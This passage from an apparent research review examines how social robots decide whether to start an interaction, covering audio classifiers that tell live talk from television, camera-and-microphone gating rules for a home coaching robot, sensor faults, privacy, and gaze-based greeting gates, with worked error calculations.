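| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 93.3 | 79.5 |
| Decision tree | 92.8 | 79.6 |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 91.3 | 69.9 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 90.5 | 68.2 |

The six algorithms perform almost equally well on new recordings, but two of them lose more than 20 points in the harder test, which uses an unfamiliar setting. Georgiou and colleagues chose the support vector classifier, which was the most consistent across their tests. Its lead over logistic regression in the hardest test is too small to mean much.

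For a robot, the recall figures are more useful than the F1 score because the two kinds of error have different effects. In the hardest test, the support vector classifier recognised 91.4% of live talk and 81.1% of media. If the gate relied on a single sample and kept the robot from starting whenever the classifier detected live talk, it would wrongly let the robot start in about 9% of conversations and wrongly block it during about 19% of television.

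How often the classifier is right when it labels sound as live talk also depends on how much conversation and television the household has. The tests used equal amounts of each. Suppose instead that the owner lives alone, watches six hours of television a day and has half an hour of conversation. The classifier would correctly label about 27 minutes of the conversation as live talk, but it would also give that label to about 68 minutes of television, so roughly seven in ten of its live-talk labels would be wrong. Owners with few visitors would get most of the false blocks, though they may be the ones who most want the robot's company.

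The averages also hide large differences between tests. With the microphone a foot from the loudspeaker, a distance missing from the training data, the support vector classifier recognised 99.8% of media samples in a test that also contained video calls, but only 60.4% in one that contained family conversations. It classifies each sample separately, so the live recordings in a test should not affect its score on media. The two tests probably used different media samples, in which case performance depends heavily on what is on television.

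### Waiting for several verdicts in a row

Each label covers only five seconds of audio, and Georgiou and colleagues suggest that a robot should wait for several that agree. Their program records a sample and checks whether it contains speech. If it does, the program calculates the 83 numbers, deletes the audio and labels the sample as live talk or media. The program issues a final verdict only when the same label has come up a set number of times in a row. A different label, or a sample without speech, resets the count to zero.

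With three samples, the robot waits at least fifteen seconds, nearly all of it spent recording. On an ordinary laptop, extracting the numbers took a little over half a second and labelling took less than a thousandth of a second.

Suppose that the television is on and each label has an 81% chance of being right, whatever the other labels were. The chances for the first three samples are:

- all three wrong: 0.19³ ≈ 0.7%
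- all three right: 0.81³ ≈ 53%

So the rule cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 19% to under 1%, but in the remaining 46% of cases the robot has no verdict yet. If it continues until three labels in a row agree, the chance that the final verdict is wrong is

*q*²(1 − *p*³) / (*p*² + *q*² − *p*²*q*²)

where *p* is the chance that one label is right and *q* the chance that it is wrong. With *p* at 0.81, this comes to 2.5%, after an average of about 23 seconds. During a real conversation, with *p* at 0.91, the final verdict would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

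The robot can require a different number of repeats for each label. A cautious designer might let it start only after three media labels in a row, but block the session at the first live label. During a conversation, this would reduce the already low chance of a wrong start from about 0.2% to 0.07%, but on a television evening it would raise the chance of a false block from 2.5% to 47%.

These figures are too optimistic because errors in the same recording are not independent. Successive samples share the same programme, loudspeaker and room. If the robot mislabels a quiet drama with natural-sounding dialogue, it will probably do so again five seconds later. Georgiou and colleagues kept whole recordings apart in their tests for the same reason.

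A high average can hide poor accuracy on hard programmes. Suppose four in five programmes are easy and get the right label 95% of the time, while the other fifth are hard and get it only 25% of the time. Average accuracy would still be 81%.

| When the television is on | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in hard programmes |
|---|---|---|
| First three labels all wrong | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Final verdict wrong | 2.5% | 19% |

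When errors are concentrated like this, waiting for three matching labels does not improve accuracy. The final decision is wrong as often as a single label, because the software eventually gets three wrong labels in a row for nearly every television programme that is hard to classify. The real error rate presumably lies between the two columns. Taking samples several minutes apart would help more than taking them back to back, since the scene may have changed or a commercial break may have started. Evidence from another sensor would help even more.

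### Situations outside the tests

All the media recordings came from three rooms in one home. Testing the classifier on a room left out of training shows whether it works in a different room of that home, but not whether it would work in a tiled studio flat or with a soundbar. The live test recordings came from only three homes, so the sample of families and voices is also small.

A more serious omission is that Georgiou and colleagues never tested television and conversation together, though families often talk over the television. They say the label should then be live talk, since someone is there talking, but the classifier had no such examples to learn from. If the sister speaks softly in the kitchen while a talk show plays beside the microphone, the television will dominate the 83 numbers.

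The program also returns no classification when there is no sound, so its result is the same for an empty house, an owner reading, and a couple who have just stopped arguing. The camera may be able to distinguish these cases, which is one reason to combine the two checks.

The 2023 work and the 2026 account by Ramnauth and colleagues differ on whether a telephone call is live talk. The 2023 work counts a call as live talk if one of the people speaking is in the room, and its test recordings include such calls. The 2026 account lists phone calls as media noise, alongside television, radio and video games. This may only be loose wording, but a designer who followed the 2026 account literally could build a robot that starts a coaching session while its owner is on the phone.

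### Other ways to recognise a television

Results tend to be less impressive on larger and more varied datasets. *Detecting Media Sound Presence in Acoustic Scenes* (Papayiannis, Amoh and colleagues, 2018) used 378 hours of recordings volunteers had collected. Its neural network detected active media with a recall of 72% and an F1 score of 71%. Part of that performance came from using several microphone channels instead of one, which improved the F1 score by 16% in relative terms.

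Newer neural networks can do far better on familiar data. In *Robust Audio Classification*, Bourahla (2023) built television detectors on top of YAMNet, a network that already recognises 521 kinds of sound. Versions trained on recordings from one living room were 99.8% accurate on other recordings from that room. But on a separate laboratory dataset, they detected the television in only 46% of clips where nothing else was playing.

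Bourahla trained the same design on two other collections, both of which came from recorders that captured people's daily lives. One was from a study of ageing and the other from a study of divorce. The table gives the percentage of laboratory clips that each version classified correctly as containing television sound or not:

| Training data | Television alone | Television with conversation | Side conversation, no television |
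|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing study | 89.6 | 79.4 | 52.5 |
| Divorce study | 77.0 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| One living room | 46.4 | 35.6 | 99.9 |

No version did well in all three situations. The version that detected television best also mistook almost half of the side conversations for television, and it made this error more often when the speakers were further from the microphone. A robot with this detector might therefore treat the sister's voice from the kitchen as part of the talk show. All three versions were about 99% accurate or better on ordinary conversation without television, so a test that left out distant speakers would have missed the problem.

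The middle column also measures something slightly different from social presence. When people talk over a programme, a television detector should report that the television is on, and a social-presence classifier should report live talk. Both would be correct, and a robot could use the two results together.

Bourahla also tried a much simpler method. The box around a loudspeaker tends to boost certain deep frequencies, so the share of energy in the deepest range might give a television away:

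energy balance = energy from 20 to 80 Hz / energy from 20 to 250 Hz

The best threshold was about 0.24 for one dataset and 0.63 for another, and the measure also changed with the loudspeaker and the volume. A fixed threshold would be of little use to a robot that must work in many homes.

Several microphones can provide information that one cannot. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) explains that a loudspeaker and a mouth can produce the same words but shape the sound differently, because a loudspeaker pushes air with a vibrating diaphragm and a person uses lips and a vocal tract. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) uses a microphone array to map how sound energy spreads in different directions, which also differs between people and loudspeakers. Both methods come from security research that aims to stop people from operating voice assistants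 with recordings. Good results on spoken commands, which are short and usually have one source, may not carry over to a living room with a television, two people and a dog.

Even a rough sense of a sound's direction helps a robot tell live talk from television, because a television normally stays in one place. In *TV-watching partner robot*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave a small robot a camera and microphone array that separated viewers' voices from the sound of the programme. This allowed the robot to understand replies, but not to judge when a remark would be welcome. It commented on the programme every 80 seconds on average, and its six test viewers rated the timing of its remarks only 3.5 out of 7.

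Another approach is to recognise particular people's voices. *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments* (Gao, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that monitored conversations between people with dementia and their carers in six homes for four months each. The first check only detected human speech. It was 94% to 100% accurate, but it let through actors and newsreaders, whose voices are also human speech. A second check kept only the clips that matched the voice of the carer or the patient.

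This second check had F1 scores between 89% and 98% in the six homes, which is strong evidence because it comes from months of ordinary life. However, the researchers had no record of the clips it rejected, so the scores don't show how often it missed a carer or patient who was speaking. For the coaching robot, the method would discard the sister's voice along with the television, so the robot would detect the conversation only when her brother answered.

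Gao and colleagues also found that conditions in the home can make a system perform worse than it did in development. One family moved the equipment into a hallway, far from where they usually talked. Another had builders working in the home, and in a third home the carer spoke almost inaudibly. In these three homes, an additional program that detected arguments scored between 63% and 71%, compared with 93% in tests before deployment.

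### The privacy cost of constant sensing

These checks work only if the robot has a microphone, and usually a camera, running before anyone has spoken to it. Some people won't accept that. Of 68 people who did not join the study by Gao and colleagues, 17 cited privacy, the most common reason. In one home that did join, the man with dementia pulled out the power cables because he believed the system was still listening outside its agreed hours. The researchers showed the couple the recordings' timestamps to prove that it wasn't.

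A privacy control can also weaken the check. Gao and colleagues let carers switch the system off when visitors came, and found that carers might forget to switch it on again. If an owner mutes a coaching robot because a guest is visiting, the robot loses its microphone when detecting another person matters most. The gate should treat a muted microphone like a broken one, and not take the lack of sound as evidence that the room is quiet.

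Processing audio and images on the robot removes part of the privacy risk. The classifier by Georgiou and colleagues takes up less than a megabyte and can run on the device. It needs to keep only five seconds of audio at a time and can delete them once it has the 83 numbers. A person detector can keep the head count and discard the image. An outsider who broke into the robot would then find no archive of family conversations or pictures.

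The robot might not need an ordinary camera. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025) describes a program that judges from a coarse heat image whether a room is occupied. In a test set of 968 images, the program missed 12 that showed an occupied room, mostly when the person's face was turned away or partly hidden. Heat images reveal much less than photographs, and they work in the dark. But the coaching robot needs to know how many people are in the room, and this program only detects whether anyone is there.

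Results processed on the device can still reveal private information. Anyone who reads a log of live-talk verdicts can tell when the owner had company and how late the visitors stayed. The 83 numbers contain no words, but those that describe the frequency spectrum may still help to identify a speaker. Local processing also protects the owner only before a session. The home system that Ramnauth and colleagues describe had a small computer for local processing and storage, but it also needed an internet connection because some components ran in the cloud.

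Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend storing summaries instead of raw data, blurring images when detail is unnecessary, and showing people what the robot is sensing and who can see the results. Visible signs matter most for visitors, who, unlike the owner, haven't agreed to the microphone and may not know it is on without an indicator light.

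## How the checks combine to start, delay or skip an interaction

The coaching robot's camera and microphone each provide uncertain information about the room, and the two may conflict, so the gate needs a rule for combining them into one decision. In 2025, Ramnauth and colleagues published such a rule for this robot, which coached autistic adults in small talk, and described how people used the robot at home.

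### A coaching robot in 25 homes

Before the home study, the researchers surveyed 50 adults with autism. Of these, 27 wanted to get better at starting conversations and 39 at keeping up a balanced exchange, but only ten had received formal training in casual conversation. The same people then watched videos of a prototype. Most saw value in practising this way, though twelve were wary of having the robot at home, and one worried that "other people may overhear my conversations." In response, and partly to protect privacy, the researchers decided that each owner should choose when the robot could be active, and that it should start an interaction only when the owner wasn't busy with other people.

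The robot was Jibo, the 11-inch-tall tabletop model from the earlier small-talk experiment. A mast held a camera with a built-in microphone just above its head. The case underneath contained a small computer, a mobile router and a battery, so the owner only had to plug it in. The researchers had the system delivered and set it up remotely, without entering anyone's home.

Each participant put the robot, Jibo, in a comfortable room and picked a daily window of up to three hours. During that window, Jibo tried to hold several short conversations at irregular intervals. Before each one, it "woke up", looked at the participant and waited for a greeting. If none came, it spoke first. After each conversation, its light ring turned blue, its voice became more formal, and it named one thing the participant had done well and one to work on.

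Twenty-five adults aged 18 to 68 used the robot, most for about a week. Ten lived with caregivers, and some of those ten had other diagnoses, such as intellectual disability or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In 225 sessions, the participants had 2,114 conversations with the robot, about nine per session.

Participants started 34% of the conversations in their first session and 64% in their last. Among the ten who lived with caregivers, who also scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits, the share rose from 14% to 55%. Among the other fifteen, it rose from 50% to 70%. Participants made eye contact with the robot in 24% of turns at first and 51% at the end. The tone and coherence of what they said didn't change significantly.

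These gains are hard to interpret because the study had no control group. People may simply have learned to greet this particular robot. Jibo also gradually extended the time it waited for a greeting, and if the wait grew from session to session, participants would have started more conversations even without improving. But the robot also gave weaker reminders as people got used to it, which should have had the opposite effect. Ramnauth and colleagues avoid strong claims about efficacy and note that a week is too short to show lasting change.

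The dialogue monitor sent back 65% of the base model's first drafts, mostly because they were too long or too specific. About 21% of replies needed a second regeneration and 1% a third. The home system seems to have been stricter than the one in the typed conversations, which released most imperfect replies with advice. As a result, most of the home system's replies took at least two calls to the language model.

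### The rule for skipping a conversation

When a conversation was due, the robot skipped it if the camera showed two or more people and the social-presence classifier labelled the sound as live talk. Ramnauth and colleagues (2026) give the same rule.

This rule is lenient because the "and" means the robot stays quiet only when both checks give a reason to. If the sound is media, for example, the robot may start a conversation however many people are in view. An "or" rule would be stricter, because either reason alone would make the robot skip the conversation.

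The table compares the two rules. It assumes that the sensors are right in every case except the last, where the camera mistakes a coat for a person.

| Situation | People counted | Sound | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner on the phone | 1 | live talk | starts | skips |
| Two people silently watching television | 2 | media | starts | skips |
| Owner talking to a visitor out of view | 1 | live talk | starts | skips |
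| Owner alone in a quiet room | 1 | no speech | starts | starts |
| Two people talking in view | 2 | live talk | skips | skips |
| Owner alone with television and a coat | 2 | media | starts | skips |

The "and" rule gives clear false permissions in two of these cases. It would interrupt the phone call, and it would start a coaching session while the owner's sister was talking to him from the kitchen. The "or" rule avoids both mistakes if the classifier labels the phone call correctly. That is uncertain, because Georgiou and colleagues tested the classifier only on loudspeaker calls. In an ordinary call, the microphone picks up one voice with long gaps.

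The "or" rule does worse in the last case, because the owner gets no coaching while the coat hangs on its hook and the camera mistakes it for a person.

For the two people watching television, the right choice depends on who they are. The owner might not mind practising in front of his wife but would hate to do it in front of a colleague. Neither rule can distinguish these cases, because the camera only counts people. Both rules also start the interaction in the quiet room, which is fine if the owner is bored but less appropriate if he has fallen asleep.

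Ramnauth and colleagues don't explain why they chose "and", but the households in their study suggest one reason. Ten participants lived with a caregiver, who must often have been in view. An "or" rule would have kept the robot silent whenever the camera saw both people, even if neither was speaking. Five parents said that the robot made it easier to begin difficult conversations with their adult children. One said that when the robot asked the son about his day, it gave parent and son a way to start talking. If the robot had gone quiet each time a parent came in, some of these conversations might not have happened.

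### Whether television was a reason to wait

The 2026 account is inconsistent about television. When discussing what they learned, Ramnauth and colleagues list "competing media" among the signs that the robot should hold back. But under their rule, a television could never cause a skip. It could even allow a conversation, because a media label was enough to let the robot start with two people in view.

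The 2025 description covers the software step by step and doesn't mention skipping a conversation because the television was on. The deployed gate therefore probably didn't check whether the television was on, and the later remark is probably about homes in general.

It may not always be right for a robot to wait for a television programme to end. For autistic users, Georgiou and colleagues suggested that the robot might keep quiet while the user was talking to someone, but approach if the user seemed to be watching too much media. They also cite a survey in which Americans watched nearly three hours of television a day on average. A gate that always waited for the television could prevent the robot from starting any interaction during the evening window.

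One participant in the home study described daily life as isolating and enjoyed chatting with the robot when "watching TV, and there's no one else to talk to." Someone absorbed in a program would presumably not want to be interrupted. Ramnauth and colleagues also found that the robot's gaze tracker sometimes mistook faces on a television for the user's, so the robot looked away from the person it was talking to. A designer could ask each owner during setup whether the robot may talk while the television is on, and let the owner change the answer later.

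### What happens after a skip

When the robot skipped a conversation, it gradually scheduled the later ones closer together, so the total for the window stayed about the same. A single false block therefore usually meant a short wait for the participant, which is much less serious than losing the whole evening's practice. The robot also varied the intervals at random to avoid becoming predictable.

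However, a robot that tries to catch up on delayed conversations may start them too often. Suppose it plans nine conversations in a three-hour window, one every twenty minutes, but a friend visits for the first two hours. To fit all nine into the last hour, the robot would have to start one about every seven minutes, just when its owner might want some peace. The designer should limit how fast the robot can catch up, even if it then misses its daily target.

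Repeated attempts also give the gate more chances to make a mistake. If a visitor sits out of view and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing, the robot has a 47% chance of interrupting at least once in six attempts. So a robot that keeps trying needs a stricter gate than one that tries only once. The robot could, for example, wait longer after any sign of live talk and require several clear results before trying again.

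Ramnauth and colleagues don't report how many conversations the gate skipped or how often it was right to skip them. The total of 2,114 doesn't show the number of skips, because the robot compensated for them and could have reached a similar total after many skips or almost none. It is therefore unclear whether the gate prevented hundreds of interruptions or was hardly ever needed.

A future study could fill this gap with fairly little effort. The robot would log the head count and sound label at every decision, including decisions to skip. Some evenings, it would also ask its owner whether a chat at a particular time, such as 6:20, would have been welcome. People's memories are imperfect, but their answers would reveal some of the false blocks that nobody complains about.

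### Why doing nothing can be the safest choice

Based on this home study, Ramnauth and colleagues claim that doing nothing was often the most important safety behaviour. They conclude that some situations should never trigger the training, however well the robot would have conducted it.

In the early sessions, Jibo's script announced that the training window had started and added, "Remember to make eye contact and greet me." A monitor that checked only tone and length would have no reason to reject this short, polite sentence. But a guest who heard it would learn that the owner was being trained to make eye contact, which the owner might never have told anyone.

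Without a count of skips, the claim about inaction is the researchers' judgement rather than a measured result. *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy* (Ramnauth, 2025) gives some idea of how much time such robots spend waiting. Across five deployments, including this one, the robots ran for 12,984 hours and spent 950 of them, about 7%, in active therapy. Much of the remaining time must have been at night or outside the hours people had chosen, so it doesn't show that the robots were right to stay quiet. But a robot that runs all day has far more opportunities to speak at the wrong moment than its few minutes of conversation suggest.

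Ramnauth also argues that roboticists too readily assume a robot should always engage and help. For example, a robot that knows where the car keys are may do better not to tell a user with dementia who might try to drive. This decision is harder than skipping a chat, because the user has asked for something and will notice the refusal.

### When the camera and microphone disagree

The gate's decision is easy when the two checks agree. When they disagree, the "and" rule always starts the interaction and the "or" rule always skips it. Neither rule uses the disagreement itself, although it is often a sign that one check has missed something.

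If the camera counts one person while the classifier detects live talk, the owner may be on the phone or talking to someone out of view, or the classifier may have mistaken a talk show for live talk. If the camera counts two people while the classifier labels the sound as media, a couple may be watching a film, or the camera may have mistaken a coat for a second person. The robot can often find out more before it decides. It could listen for another fifteen seconds and, if its camera can turn, look towards the kitchen door.

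Ramnauth and colleagues propose something similar for the dialogue monitor. Several observers, rather than one, would judge each reply independently, each checking a different kind of rule. A separate program would combine their verdicts by majority vote, by a weighted score, or by requiring all of them to approve. The system would treat disagreement as a warning and respond cautiously, such as by delaying its reply, asking a question or admitting that it was unsure. They haven't tried this in a deployment, but the idea would work equally well for a camera and a microphone.

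The checks should also fail for different reasons, because otherwise their agreement means little. A television, for example, could trigger both by mistake. The camera might count a talk-show host as a second person while the classifier labels the host's speech as live conversation. Even the lenient "and" rule would then stop the robot from interacting with an owner who is alone.

Ramnauth and colleagues also suggest that perception checks may need to restrict the dialogue when the context is ambiguous. This would give the robot more options than starting normally or staying silent. They don't describe a detailed design, but a simple version would add one condition to the dialogue monitor. Whenever a second person might be present, the monitor would reject any mention of training, earlier conversations or how well the owner is doing, and allow only remarks suitable for anyone to overhear.

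At ten past six, the talk show is on and the robot detects a sleeve behind the kitchen door, which could be the sister's or just a coat's. The robot could then say "Good evening" and wait. If the sister is there, she only hears it greet her brother. Otherwise, he can reply and start practising. His reply also shows that he is willing to talk, which the robot's sensors can't detect.

The restriction makes the robot less useful, because it would have to hold back its feedback, which 21 of the 25 participants in the home study seem to have valued highly. It could save the feedback until both checks indicate that the owner is alone. But if the coat stays on its hook all week, he would get pleasant small talk and very little coaching during that time.

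### Missing and out-of-date sensor data

All of these rules depend on a working camera and microphone. The home system used two watchdog programs to check for faults. The first ran at the start of each session and tested the camera, the microphone and the connection to Jibo. The second ran at the end of each day and checked the sizes of the recorded files. Both emailed the results to the researchers, who could log in remotely to look for any problems. Ramnauth and colleagues describe these programs as guardrails for the infrastructure because they keep the data, which everything else depends on, from getting worse unnoticed.

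This arrangement leaves some gaps. Sessions lasted an hour and a quarter on average, so if the camera failed ten minutes into one, people might not find out until the evening. Checking file sizes will reveal a recorder that stopped early, but an hour of uncompressed sound takes up the same space whether it contains conversation or silence. The emails also don't stop the robot from talking. Ramnauth and colleagues say the watchdogs report faults to people, but don't mention any link between the watchdogs and the gate.

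A link is especially important under the "and" rule, which skips a conversation only if both checks detect a reason to. A broken camera that reports zero people or a broken microphone that reports no speech can't provide that reason, so either fault would make the robot more likely to start. The "or" rule is somewhat safer because the other sensor can still block the conversation by itself, but it also treats a broken sensor as one that has detected no problem.

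The designer can fix this by giving each check a third possible result, "unknown", and making the gate wait or use a restricted greeting when it receives one. The gate should also treat a result as unknown once it is too old. Somebody can walk in within seconds, so the designer might let each head count expire after five or ten seconds.

A frozen camera is harder to catch, since the program may keep attaching the current time to the same old picture. The person detector will then keep reporting, with high confidence, that the owner is alone on the sofa. Successive images from a working camera nearly always differ slightly because of electronic noise, so a watchdog can look for a run of identical ones. It can also detect an audio fault by checking whether the microphone picks up the robot's own voice, for example when Jibo says "Hello".

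Network faults can affect the gate too. In the home system, the program that looked for speech used Google's online speech-to-text service, and the classifier ran only if that program detected speech. If the connection failed, the program might detect none even in a noisy room, and the gate would not hold the robot back. The same failure would have cut off the base model, which ran in the cloud, so Jibo would have had little to say. A newer robot with a language model on board could keep talking, so its designer would need to make sure the speech check also ran locally.

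In the study, researchers read the emails and fixed the faults. People who buy a robot usually don't have that help, so the robot has to tell them about the problem itself, perhaps by saying that its camera isn't working. Until the problem is fixed, the robot could avoid starting conversations but still answer when its owner speaks to it.

### When silence would do harm

Staying silent works reasonably well as the home coach's fallback because a conversation missed at six o'clock can usually wait until half past. The same research group also built a robot for a setting where waiting could make things worse.

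RESET, short for Robot-Enhanced Social Emotional Therapy, ran for a month in an American public school for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The robot was in a room where staff take pupils who become overwhelmed in class. It could make small talk, lead breathing exercises, encourage a child to explore the surroundings, or draw and tell stories with the child. Ramnauth and colleagues wanted the children to calm down and return to class sooner, so a long conversation with the robot was not a sign of success.

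Each activity had its own dialogue monitor, with rules suited to that activity. Above these monitors, a supervisor controlled whether the robot started an activity, stayed silent, stopped or switched to something else. It relied less on the child's exact words than on patterns such as long silences, repeated refusals, rapid changes of topic or fixation on one.

Suppose a boy keeps going back to an argument that upset him. The small-talk monitor might approve every question the robot asks, because each is kind and on topic, even though together the questions keep him thinking about the argument. The supervisor can interrupt him and start a breathing exercise, which would be rude in an ordinary conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues call this a protective override and compare it to a safety controller that takes over from a robot's main controller. The home gate has no equivalent, since it can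 only allow or skip one kind of activity.

An upset child may find questions and advice tiring, so the robot often did better to speak slowly, say less or say nothing. The supervisor had to judge whether a silence was helping the child recover or letting the child get worse. When the supervisor couldn't tell what state the child was in, the system used cautious defaults.

Because the supervisor can interrupt, its mistakes are more serious. It might cut off a child who has finally begun to explain what happened. In a school, staff can step in, and Ramnauth and colleagues stress that people must be able to review and override what the robot does. In a private home, there may be nobody else to do this. Their 2026 account shows that this kind of supervisor can run in a real school, but it gives no figures for how often the robot interrupted, how often the supervisor chose well, or whether children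 recovered sooner after an interruption.

Separating the choice of activity from the activity itself also makes faults easier to trace. If a session with a child goes badly, the engineers can check whether the supervisor chose the wrong activity or the robot carried out the right one poorly. The designer of a home coach can likewise check the head count, the sound label and the gate's rule separately. If the robot interrupts its owner's phone call even though the camera correctly counted one person and the classifier correctly detected live talk, the fault is in the rule, and better sensors would not have prevented the interruption.

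## Nonverbal signals before the first word

A gate that skips conversations when other people are present can still let the robot disturb an owner who is alone but reading, dozing or in no mood for company. His reaction to a greeting comes too late to prevent the disturbance.

*Initiation Safety* (Meng and Cruz, 2026) argues that detecting a person does not show that the person wants to be addressed. It proposes that a robot first make small silent movements, and speak only if the person's reaction suggests that a greeting would be welcome.

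### Permission to start as a separate check

Safety work on robots usually covers physical safety, such as limits on force and collisions, and how a robot behaves once an interaction has started. Meng and Cruz add "initiation authorization", a check on whether the robot may take its first hard-to-undo social action. That action is often a word, but it can also be stepping into someone's space or reaching for an object before the person has agreed. Cleaning can also need this kind of permission. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) had a language model decide from camera images whether a robot simulating a vacuum cleaner should start work in a home. They found the approach promising but reported problems with consistency, bias and speed.

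According to Meng and Cruz, most robots that greet people follow a simpler rule and speak as soon as an engagement score, which estimates how receptive a person seems, passes a fixed threshold. But people look at robots for many reasons. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) cites earlier work in which people looked at a robot partner for longer than at a human one in a similar task. A curious visitor could therefore pass the threshold without wanting a conversation.

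Current AI models don't reliably judge by themselves when to speak first. In *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) played scenes from settings such as shops and reception desks to five real-time AI services. The services spoke in 18% to 34% of the scenes where someone needed help and in 22% to 66% of those where silence was right. All five spoke more often in the scenes that called for silence, though the comparison is rough because the help scenes were real recordings and the others were generated by a model. When asked aloud at the end of a scene whether to step in, the services scored well on the scenes that called for silence but badly on those that called for help, which may reflect a tendency to answer no.

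### How probe–authorize–speak works

Meng and Cruz built their method, probe–authorize–speak (PAS), on ARI, a humanoid robot that greets people at a doorway. The program repeats the same steps ten times a second.

It first tracks the people in view and combines their gaze, speech, approach and dwell time (how long they stay nearby) into an engagement score *e*. It then chooses a silent action, which depends on how much interest the person has shown:

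| Level | What the person does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | is nearby | stays still |
| 1 | makes brief eye contact | turns its head towards the person |
| 2 | keeps paying attention and doesn't walk away | turns its body to face the person |
| 3 | stays nearby for several seconds | keeps facing the person |

The level can drop again if the person looks away. The part of the program that chooses these movements has no means of producing speech, so a mistake there can't cause an early greeting. Only the gate can release the first word, and it requires both a high enough score and a high enough level:

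*e* ≥ τ(*ρ*) and level ≥ 2

The dialogue model starts only after that. Operators can change the threshold τ without retraining the robot by adjusting *ρ*, a setting that runs from bold to conservative. As a hypothetical example, a shop might set the threshold at 0.5 and a clinic at 0.8. The robot would then greet a person who had reached level 2 and scored 0.6 in the shop but not in the clinic. Because *ρ* changes only the threshold, the robot has to wait for level 2 even at the boldest setting.

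If the coaching robot used this method, it would turn its head when its owner glanced over from the talk show. If he looked back at the screen, the robot would stay silent, and his sister in the kitchen would hear nothing. If he kept looking, the robot would turn to face him and, once his score was high enough, say "Good evening".

Meng and Cruz are inconsistent about when the gate opens. Their text and algorithm require level 2, but their table of levels mentions the gate only at level 3. The algorithm is more explicit, so they probably used level 2. A robot that waited for level 3 would greet fewer people who had only paused while walking past.

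They also don't explain how much each cue adds to the score. A person who is speaking could be talking to the robot or on the phone, and a score that treated all speech as engagement would make the robot more likely to interrupt a call. The score and the level also rely on some of the same cues. Someone who stood looking at a clock just above the robot might raise both, so requiring both protects people less than two independent checks would.

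### One replayed encounter

In their one published comparison, Meng and Cruz took the engagement score they had logged during a single doorway encounter and replayed it under two rules. The robot would have spoken after about 3 seconds with a simple threshold and after about 10 with PAS. The score had reached the threshold at 3 seconds, so the extra delay came from waiting for the required level, as the designers intended.

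The replay shows that PAS can hold back a greeting that a simple threshold would allow. It doesn't show that people prefer the later greeting, and someone who had come to the door with a question might find ten seconds of silent attention stranger than an early "hello". The score came from a recording, so the person couldn't react differently to the two rules, and a robot that stood still for ten seconds and then spoke would have produced the same result. The replay therefore can't test the main idea, that small movements prompt useful evidence about what a person wants.

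When the robot says its first word, the program logs a margin:

Δ = *e* − τ(*ρ*)

The margin was 0.03 under PAS and 0.06 under the simple threshold. It shows how narrowly the score passed, which could help an operator reviewing a complaint, but a larger margin doesn't mean a better greeting. A robot with a simple threshold speaks the moment the score crosses it, so its margin mostly reflects how far the score jumped in the last tenth of a second. The program also logs no margin when the robot stays silent, so false blocks can't be identified from these records. A designer could fix that by also saving the highest score and level from each encounter in which the robot never spoke.

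Meng and Cruz propose a user study with three versions of the robot: PAS at its default setting, PAS at a conservative setting, and the simple threshold. Each participant would come to the doorway once, following a script in which they were on the phone, in a conversation or open to interaction. They would then rate how awkward and how natural the encounter felt. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The study lacks a version that waits just as long without moving, so even a clear preference for PAS wouldn't show whether the movements or only the delay helped.

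### Watching for a response

Roboticists were testing people's willingness to interact long before PAS. One method, contingency detection, checks whether a person's behaviour changes just after the robot gives a signal. Chu, Bullard and Thomaz (2014), in *Multimodal Real-Time Contingency Detection for HRI*, tried it on the humanoid robot Curi. Their program compared sound and the movement of the person's head, torso, arms and legs in the two seconds before a greeting with those in the three seconds after it. It didn't have to recognise any particular gesture, so if someone tying a shoe stood up, waved or just looked round, any of these would count as a response.

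In the live test, seven people talked on the phone, read a book or walked towards Curi, which then said "Hi". As instructed, they responded in half of the 84 trials and ignored the robot in the other half. The best F1 score for detecting a response was 0.72, using sound alone, and adding movement lowered it to 0.54. Even 0.72 is weak, because a program that labelled every trial as a response would have scored 0.67.

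The classifiers with the best F1 score recognised 83% of the real responses but mistook 52% of the ignored greetings for responses. Another sound classifier, trained on data from three people instead of two, made that mistake only 19% of the time but recognised just 52% of the real responses. Its F1 score was lower, at 0.61, but it would suit a cautious robot better because the robot would less often keep talking to someone who had ignored it.

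Curi had also already said "Hi" aloud. Chu and colleagues had planned to test a wave too, but it was so slow that people in a pilot were confused when the robot didn't react to them until the wave was over. They noticed that people tended to answer speech with speech and a wave with a gesture. A silent turn of the head would therefore probably get a silent answer. The robot would have to recognise that answer from movement, which was the less reliable cue in the live test.

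The program also missed some people who were willing to talk. Participants on the phone sometimes told their caller to "hold on" and then spoke to Curi, but their sound and movement hardly changed, so the program had little to detect.

A person who responds to the robot isn't always willing to talk, though. In some of the recordings made for training, a person looked at the robot, said "hold on" and looked away. Chu and colleagues first counted this as no response, then decided it was a subtle response and left those examples out. A robot that treats every response as willingness would keep talking to someone who had just asked it to wait. PAS reduces this risk by requiring continued attention.

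The home coaching robot spoke first if its owner didn't greet it, which made sense because its owners had asked for practice. PAS would treat the same lack of response as a reason to stay quiet.

### Finding a good moment to interrupt

Interruptibility is how open a person is to being interrupted. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) studied it with 42 people who built wooden structures in a mock workshop and sometimes took a break. A robot repeatedly came in to ask for help, either at random times, when a human operator watching through its camera told it to, or when a program judged that the person was free. The program based its judgment on posture, face direction, and nearby objects such as phones and books, and the judgment had to stay the same for 2.5 seconds.

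| How the robot chose its moment | Interruptions during building work | Median rating for timing and consideration |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41% | 4 |
| Program | 32% | 7 |
| Human operator | 4% | 9 |

The ratings combine two questions with five-point answers. People rated the robot much more highly when it used the program to time interruptions, even though the program avoided only some of the bad ones. They completed about as many tasks regardless of how the robot timed its interruptions.

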